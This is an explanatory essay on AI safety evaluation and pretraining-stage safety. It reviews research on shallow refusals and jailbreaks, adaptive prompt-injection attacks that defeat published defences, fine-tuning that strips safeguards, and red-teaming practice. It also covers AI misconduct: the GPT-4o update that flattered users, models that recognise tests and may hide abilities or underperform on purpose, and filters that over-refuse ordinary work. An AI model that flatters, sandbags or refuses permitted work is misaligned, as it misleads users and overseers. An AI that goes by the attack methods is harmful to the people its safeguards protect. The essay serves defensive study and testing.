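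A refusal tends to open with a phrase like "I can't help with that", and once the model has written it, the rest follows naturally. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. If something gets it past the opening without refusing, it may continue much as it would have without the safety training. This also helps explain why later fine-tuning can undo refusals so easily, since it only needs to disturb the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the model's behaviour on those tokens.

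Later work suggests that the shallowness is partly a fault of the usual training methods. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal activity partway through harmful replies. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activity at that point clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the reply got longer. The model kept writing even though its internal activity contained information about the harm.

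*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged post-training in stages. The researchers measured how strongly training had suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has typically faded, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with a standard one. The staged models also held up better against attacks that bypass the start of a reply. Safety training after pretraining can therefore affect later parts of a reply than it did in 2024, which weakens one argument for building safety in earlier. These results do not establish whether someone with the weights can remove the suppression.

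### Facts the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models whose weights an attacker can change at will. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from some of the training data. The filter first checked documents against a list of keywords, and more than 90% passed because they contained too few of the listed terms. In the milder version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The strict version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

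The researchers measured the effect with questions on biology that is fairly harmless but overlaps with dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, to models trained on the full data. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model couldn't compare answer options. A developer who tested the models only without tampering would have had little reason to prefer either approach.

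The models differed when the researchers fine-tuned them to restore the knowledge. Existing post-training protections typically fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models substantially resisted it through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. The likely reason is that post-training mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little more training uncovers it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning.

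O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The biology data and test questions they used belong to a collection that reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

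The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, they could still use harmful information when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 new questions that came with the relevant scientific abstract, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented much of this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination of methods held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

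That weakness is most serious for a published model connected to a search tool, but it could be useful for a model on a company's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vetted biologists. Access would then depend on ordinary software that the provider controls.

### Teaching a model to behave during pretraining

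Removing bad examples works less well if the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored each passage of a set of web text for harm from 0 to 5, then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text. They tried keeping only the safest text, and also tried rewriting moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses and gives its reasons, then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

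The researchers also inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages in the training data. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when text is turning harmful. While the model writes a reply, software can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to produce the tag next.

All the models then received conventional safety training, after which each complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, as a customer might do for innocent reasons, and tested them again. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

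| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The model that had seen only safe text did worst. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to recognise and handle harmful material. They also found that attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when tags were added in pretraining, and about 30% of the time when tags were added only in later fine-tuning.

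This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between early and late safety work, and the gap is large. But the model with the full method also saw far more safety text, including about 100 billion tokens of synthetic material, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of using more safety text. The comparison of tags has a similar problem, because the model that received them late had standard pretraining and may have lacked the rewritten text as well as the early tags. The harmful requests came from standard test sets, which are weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

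O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on some of these models and found weaker protection. Versions of a filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples could still get past their safeguards. They suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies, which would fit both sets of results. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on particular facts, and the model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to filter narrowly and to explain the remaining material rather than remove it.

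### Does the safety material have to come first?

Several of the same researchers then varied when the safety material was introduced, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the rewritten passages and refusals from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training before receiving them, and one group never received them.

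With ordinary text generation, the safest models were often those whose training on safety material began 20% or 60% of the way through. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the best starting point was about 20%. Starting from the beginning worked best when software used the warning tags to steer the reply, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from learning some language and general knowledge before training on the safety material begins.

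Models that started safety material later were trained on less of it in total, so timing and quantity changed together here too. But the safest models were not simply those trained on the most safety material, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. Even the late starters had been trained only on safe text until then, so the results don't show that a developer can ignore safety for the first half of training.

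*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studies misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that conflict with those of its developer or user. The researchers suspected that models learn to expect bad behaviour from AI systems because so much writing describes it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave one of them extra synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of its training text. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios and asked them to choose between two actions in each. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

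Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rate only to 31%. The researchers had written the documents to match these scenarios, so they also tested scenarios without matching documents. The rate in those scenarios fell from 40% to 6%, which suggests that the model had not just memorized answers.

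All the models then received identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra documents. The comparison put post-training at a disadvantage, because its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios were about deception and power. A fairer test would use the same kind of example in pretraining and post-training.

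Adding the extra documents late in pretraining worked nearly as well as including them from the start. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the final 1% of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, whereas a late addition can start from an existing model and takes much less processor time to revise.

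It is less clear how well the effect survives the post-training that leading developers now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which concerns training on such documents between pretraining and post-training, describes the evidence as mixed. One of the 2026 studies it reviews found that the benefits could persist through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Another found that they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and it found no clear improvement in more realistic conversations or agent tasks. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or training to reason at length.

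### The price in ability, and the problem of size

These methods reduce the models' ability only slightly. Maini and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary web text averaged 42.8% on standard tests, while those trained with the rewritten passages, refusals and ethics articles averaged 42.9%. In their main test, the models handled harmless requests on sensitive subjects no worse, though the researchers also mention a modest increase in needless refusals. Sam and colleagues saw no obvious loss from starting earlier.

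In Tice and colleagues' tests, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when they added the documents throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they added them late. On an easy science test, the score fell from 85% to 74% with the documents throughout, but only to 83% with late addition. They did only one run of each kind, so some of this may be chance. If it isn't, adding the documents late is cheaper and lowers scores less, with almost no loss of alignment.

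The size of the models is a bigger reason for caution. Models with 1.7 or 6.9 billion parameters are far smaller than leading commercial ones, and can't do the long tasks with tools that make agents risky. Tice and colleagues measured which of two actions a model prefers, which is very different from observing what an agent does over several hours with access to somebody's email. The effect could also grow with scale. They cite earlier research in which models tended to revert towards what they had learned in pretraining, and this tendency appeared stronger in larger models trained on more data. But larger models also go through much more post-training, which could remove the effect. Testing this would require pretraining at least two large models that differ only in their safety material, which few organisations could afford.

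## Why can one round of testing before release not show that a system is safe?

Suppose the developer of the email assistant tries 10,000 attacks on it in the week before release and every one fails. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the assistant is safe. The tests are a tiny sample compared with the billion times customers may use the product. Attackers will adjust to the defence once they can try it for themselves. The developer will keep changing the model and its tools. Real conversations may also differ from the test ones, sometimes so obviously that the model can tell them apart.

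### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Call the chance of a failure in any one use p. If the tests are a random sample of real uses, the chance that n tests in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high failure rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which

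(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3. After n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't distinguish an assistant that never fails from one that fails 300,000 times. Even a billion tests without a failure would still allow about three failures in the next billion uses.

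How much this matters depends on how much harm each failure does. Few people will care if the assistant writes 300,000 clumsy summaries out of a billion, but the product is a disaster if it sends 300,000 passport numbers to strangers.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Testers usually pick harder cases than ordinary users produce, so a clean run is more reassuring about ordinary users than the rule suggests. It is less reassuring about attackers, because they don't choose their messages at random.

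### An attacker can try again

If each attempt at an attack works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of working at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
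|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even if a developer reports that 1% of attack attempts succeed, most persistent attackers may still get through the system.

Independence is a reasonable assumption only in some cases. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can fail 99 times and then work. But an average of 1% could also mean that one message in a hundred always works and the others never do. Repeating a single message would then gain the attacker nothing, while sending 100 different ones would again succeed about 63% of the time. The formula also shows that limiting k, the number of attempts, is a defence. Suspending an account after five blocked attempts makes a 1% weakness much harder to use, even though the model itself is no better.

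The number of attempts matters just as much when developers test whether a model has a dangerous ability. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique published on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks, with one attempt at each. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

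### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even when a test finds no failures, some of its messages may have come close to causing one, and researchers can measure how close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

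Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that one particular query produces the unwanted behaviour if someone sends it over and over. A tester who sends each query once sees only a refusal. A tester who measures elicitation probabilities might see that one query in the set would get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and users send each once, the chance of at least one failure is

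1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different probability for each attempt. The queries with the largest probabilities often contribute most of the risk, and a larger set of queries will usually include some with even larger probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probability, p, grows fairly regularly with the number of queries, with −log p following a power law.

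Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 queries has a probability of 1 in 100. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 1 in 10, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3. A developer who saw no failures among the first 1,000 queries would have good reason to expect some soon after release.

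To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, and it was too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the largest, gave predictions that were too low in 72% of cases. Predicting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

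The method is only a partial remedy. It fits a line to the ten largest probabilities in the sample, so a few unusual queries can distort the forecast. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a 100,000-fold increase, and Jones and colleagues report accurate forecasts for increases of at most 1,000-fold. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody changes tactics after a refusal. These assumptions may be roughly true for ordinary users.

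### Attackers adjust to the defence they meet

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to see what happens when attackers change tactics. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with fixed lists of old attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

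The team attacked each defence with whichever of its methods seemed most promising. The automated methods all run in a loop in which software proposes attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the best ones. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Extra text in the prompt reminds the model what to follow | Above 95% for all three |
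| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns to resist a collection of examples | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | The system secretly tests whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | One failed in every case, the other in 76% |

The defenses did much worse than earlier results had shown. One of the trained models had let through 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test set for agents that use tools, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, had done well in O'Brien and colleagues' tests until somebody tampered with the weights. Here it failed in 100% of cases without any tampering. The hidden check that failed in 76% of cases failed in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

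The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both people and software attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests only with software will therefore miss attacks that a crowd finds. The result doesn't mean that a typical person attacks better than the software, because hundreds of people were competing with one program and a challenge counted as beaten if anyone succeeded.

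Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, let the attack software revise each attack many times, and in some tests gave it the filter's confidence score. A stranger writing to the email assistant would usually have less to work with. The success rates can't be compared between defences because the tests differed. The researchers still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks, but stacking several didn't solve the problem.

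All 12 defences in the study depend at some point on how a model reacts to text. The study did not include designs that use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, such as CaMeL, which several of the study's researchers helped develop. So the results don't show that a determined attacker can break every defence.

These results are stronger evidence against static tests than against single rounds of testing. A developer who hired many adaptive attackers for one round before release would learn much more than from a fixed list of attacks. But later attackers can use methods that nobody knew during the test, and the developer's result doesn't cover those. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that a developer can at best try hard to break it and fail.

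### The product changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a system, with particular settings and tools. Customers often change that version by fine-tuning it on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ten harmful examples could remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading model. The training was done through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

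Later experiments had similar results, including one in which Maini and colleagues fine-tuned small models on school mathematics. So if a developer tests a model and then lets customers fine-tune it, some customers will use a version that the developer hasn't tested. The developer can rerun the tests on each customer's version, but that takes more than one round of testing.

Changing a single setting can also have a large effect. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, attacked 15 commercial models from five developers. One was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which has an optional reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks in long conversations succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI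 models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that reasoning was off by default and that the researchers found no public benchmark or developer's documentation that showed such a difference.

Giving a model new tools can expose weaknesses it already had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which Anthropic had the model operate a graphical interface. There, it produced dangerous material that it rarely or never produced in conversation. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, behaved similarly in the same setting. Anthropic concluded that its usual training probably works less well in graphical interfaces. The developer of the email assistant could run into the same problem by letting a well-tested model edit attachments.

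Released systems change most often through the developer's own updates, which can go wrong even when the developer tests each one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

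The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. It suspected that several changes had each looked helpful but had combined badly, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These changes may have weakened an older signal that had kept flattery in check.

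The testing failed because none of the tests measured flattery, so running the same tests again later would have missed it too. OpenAI limited the damage because it was monitoring the model after release and ran it on its own servers, which let it restore the old version within days. The case supports continuing to test after release, as long as the developer adds new tests when users report something unexpected.

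### One question is not a conversation

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses, but real users keep talking. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations, because people tend to get harmful information out of a model gradually. Each question can look innocent even when the whole conversation makes the purpose clear. In the method Business Standard describes, a second model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

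Cisco's study gives an idea of how much single prompts miss. It used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations with 6,986 prompts in total. SC Media gives these success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
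| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would choose Gemini 3 Pro over Nova Micro, but one who also saw the second would choose Nova Micro. Single-prompt and conversational tests measure different things, and single-prompt tests don't always make a model look safer. All three Amazon models were harder to attack in conversation than with single prompts.

Part of the increase for the other models may come from having more attempts. Conversations in the study contained about five prompts on average. If each prompt worked independently at the single-prompt rate, at least one of the five would succeed about 17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to what Cisco found. For GPT-5.4 the figure would be about 13%, but Cisco found nearly 25%. The comparison is rough, since the prompts in a conversation are related and Cisco didn't use the same ones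 in both tests. Still, it suggests that adapting to the model's answers helped against some models and made little difference against others.

Cisco benefits when companies worry about AI security, and newer models have since replaced several of those it tested. But academic researchers have found the same pattern with agents. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes a testing system from EPFL, a Swiss university, that divides a harmful goal into smaller requests and adapts them during the conversation. The researchers tried 176 harmful tasks on agents built from leading models, and with some models the agents completed about twice as many as in existing single-prompt tests. Attack success rates were similar in all seven languages tested, although the researchers had expected attacks to work better in languages with little training data, as earlier studies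 of chatbots had found. A weakness found in chatbots may therefore not exist in agents, or vice versa.

Refusals are a poor measure of safety even within a single exchange. A model that declines every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not give a person in crisis the kind answer and helpline number they need. The Anthropic paper therefore recommends counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

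Grading adds its own errors. Developers often have another language model judge the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. According to Business Standard, such a judge may mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains the harmful information. If the judge misses half of all failures, the rule of three's upper bound after 10,000 tests with no recorded failure rises from 3/10,000 to about 6/10,000. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

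### Models can recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, tools that return inconsistent results, or an obstacle that seems to exist only to tempt the model. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness".

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity during simulated scenarios. A second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes company figures in which Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

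That is a large share, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other safety results. The tools used to measure awareness may also miss some of it or detect it where there is none. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

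A model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, or it might perform badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model could hide a dangerous ability during a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and thinks part of the explanation is what a model believes the test is about. For instance, a model that takes an obstacle for a puzzle might try harder to get round it than it would in a real office. Developers therefore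 can't correct for recognition by assuming that every score is too good.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that passing a test should reduce suspicion of a model only to the extent that the test would have caught a dangerous one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, a pass reduces the chance to about 8%. A developer deciding whether to release the model sees the same result in both cases, and may have no good way to find out how many dangerous models the test would catch.

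Making tests more realistic helps for a while. Anthropic has begun to build scenarios from real transcripts of work inside the company. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has models continue them, though simulated tools can still reveal that the model is being tested. OpenAI also warns that a scenario that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A good test can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes it and no attacker sees it.

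### What a single round can still do

A small test is good at finding common failures. If the email assistant obeys planted instructions 10% of the time, 30 random tests have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the rate is 1%, a 95% chance takes about 300 tests. A developer who skips small tests risks releasing a product with faults that an afternoon's work would have exposed. A failure found in a test is valid however small the test was, since one leaked passport number is enough to show that the assistant can leak them.

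Fixed tests are also useful for comparing versions. In OpenAI's study of real use, models that scored better on the test tended to behave better outside it, even though the test did not accurately predict the absolute rates. This supports running a regression suite on every update. Cisco proposes that developers hold a release for review if attack success rises by more than three percentage points in the most vulnerable categories, or if the success rates for single prompts and for conversations differ by more than 15 points in either direction. Eight of the 15 models Cisco tested exceeded the 15-point limit.

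It helps if developers claim no more than they measured. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety test as a scientist reads a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The 10,000 failed attacks on the email assistant show that this version, with these tools, resisted those attacks, but not that it is secure against prompt injection. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic similarly recommends that developers decide what they are measuring before they begin, check AI judges against human ones, and publish the uncertainty along with the score.

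A modest safety claim can still justify a small release. With an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, a trial of 1,000 uses should produce at most 0.3 failures on average, so probably nobody will be harmed. The same test result is much weaker support for offering the assistant to everyone at once, and weaker still for publishing the model's weights, because the developer can't recall them when somebody finds an attack that the testers missed.

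## How does continuous red teaming work?

In continuous red teaming, a red team repeatedly attacks a product and the developer fixes the failures it finds. In each round, the red team decides which attackers to imitate, attacks the product, judges which attacks worked and ranks the product's failures by severity. The developer fixes the most serious failures and saves the attacks that exposed them. The red team then repeats the saved attacks on the fixed product and searches for new ones, including any that outsiders have started to use.

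Many companies test their products more than once without doing continuous red teaming. An annual or quarterly exercise improves on a single test before release, but it leaves long gaps between tests and often ends in a report that nobody has to act on. The table shows the typical form of each approach, though real programmes mix them.

| | One-off | Periodic | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned release | A date, such as the end of a quarter | A short cycle, plus any new version, tool or attack seen in use |
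| Attacks | New at the time | Often the previous list with additions | Stored attacks and new ones in every round |
| Target | The version due for release | The version in use that day | The whole current product, and the next version |
| Output | A report for the release decision | A report to compare with the last one | Repairs, training data and new regression tests |
| Who acts on it | Whoever approves the release | Often a security or compliance team | A named team that owns the repairs |

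### Choosing what to attack

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. For the email assistant, the harm might be that a stranger obtains a passport number. The team would look for every way the number could leave the mailbox, including sent mail, calendar invitations and links the user might click. A team that starts from a list of known attacks may spend weeks on attacks that could never harm the assistant's users.

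For each case, the Microsoft team records the system, the person who causes the failure, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In one example, a scammer uses an indirect prompt injection to make an email assistant show the user a malicious link, and the impact depends on where the link leads.

The red team also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice, because people can cause failures without bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who wasn't looking for it, although most safety research assumes an adversary.

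Developers need to update the threat model as the product changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating red teaming, especially after a change to a system's structure. A more capable model can also introduce new weaknesses, because it may decode disguised instructions that the previous model could not.

### Finding attacks with people and software

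Amazon (2025) describes using staff, outside specialists and software to attack its Nova models. Staff developed more than 300 attack techniques and rated variations partly on how new they were to the current version of the model. ActiveFence, an outside firm, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. The software starts with prompts that people think may cause a failure and has a language model write variations. Variations that succeed become examples for the next batch.

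Software makes it practical to send the same prompt many times and estimate how often it causes harm. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, for this kind of work, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it allowed the company's red team to move from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

AI agents can now also do much of the setup for red teaming. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode. One person described the goals in plain language, and the agent chose and ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized Meta model, in about three hours. The run covered only some of the available attacks, and a comprehensive assessment would take days. Some underlying models refused to design legitimate tests because the goals looked harmful, so the researchers used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company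 Moonshot AI, as both the attacker and the judge.

Nobody has formally compared this agent with expert testers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, says that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, and attacks with few earlier examples to copy. This fits the results of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, in which people collectively beat challenges that the software had failed. Microsoft's testers also found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as mathematically optimized ones, and that the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a product.

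Red teaming can be hard on testers, who may have to read a great deal of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to and giving them mental health support. Such support matters more in a continuous programme because the exposure doesn't end after a few weeks. Software can sort the easy cases, but that may leave people with the most disturbing or ambiguous answers.

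### Judging whether an attack worked

It is easy to check whether some attacks succeeded. For example, ordinary software can detect whether the assistant sent a passport number to an attacker. Deciding whether an answer gives useful help with a crime is much harder, and developers usually leave it to another language model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are reliable for simple judgments, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. They are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the Microsoft team has relied on specialists. This limitation is serious because some of the most dangerous failures are in these fields.

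Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attack attempts succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 2% of the failed attempts. It will correctly flag 90 attacks and wrongly flag 198, so fewer than a third of its findings will be real. If the developer then reduces the true success rate to 0.1%, the judge will flag 9 real successes and about 200 false ones, so the red team will spend a larger share of its review time on false alarms.

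Srivastava and colleagues add that an attack success rate describes only one test session and may not be reproducible. They recommend running a test several times to get a usable estimate. If a weekly round of 200 attack attempts produces 12 successes one week and 8 the next, the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the latest repair worked.

### Ranking and repairing the failures

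When software can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, the slow part becomes deciding which findings to fix, which risks the company will accept, and which findings are the judge's mistakes. Help Net Security warns that a company could easily mistake a screen listing 232 critical findings for security.

At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product teams fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI system that processed uploaded videos. Testers found that an outdated video component would let an attacker reach internal resources. The product team updated the component to fix the known flaw. It also took a step towards secure by design by isolating the component from the network, which limited what a future flaw there could do.

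The developer of the email assistant would have similar choices. A filter can quickly block a newly discovered kind of message. Amazon filters its models' inputs and outputs partly because filters let it respond faster to new threats. Retraining takes longer but may teach the model to resist related messages that the filter would miss. If neither works, the developer can take away the assistant's tool for sending email whenever it reads a message from a stranger. The right choice depends partly on how much harm the attack could do while the developer works on a slower fix.

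Repairs can also make a product refuse too much. A filter that blocks every message would stop every attack, so a team that measures only attack success will reward bad repairs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes prototype filters that Anthropic tuned for robustness. They refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make them unusable in a product.

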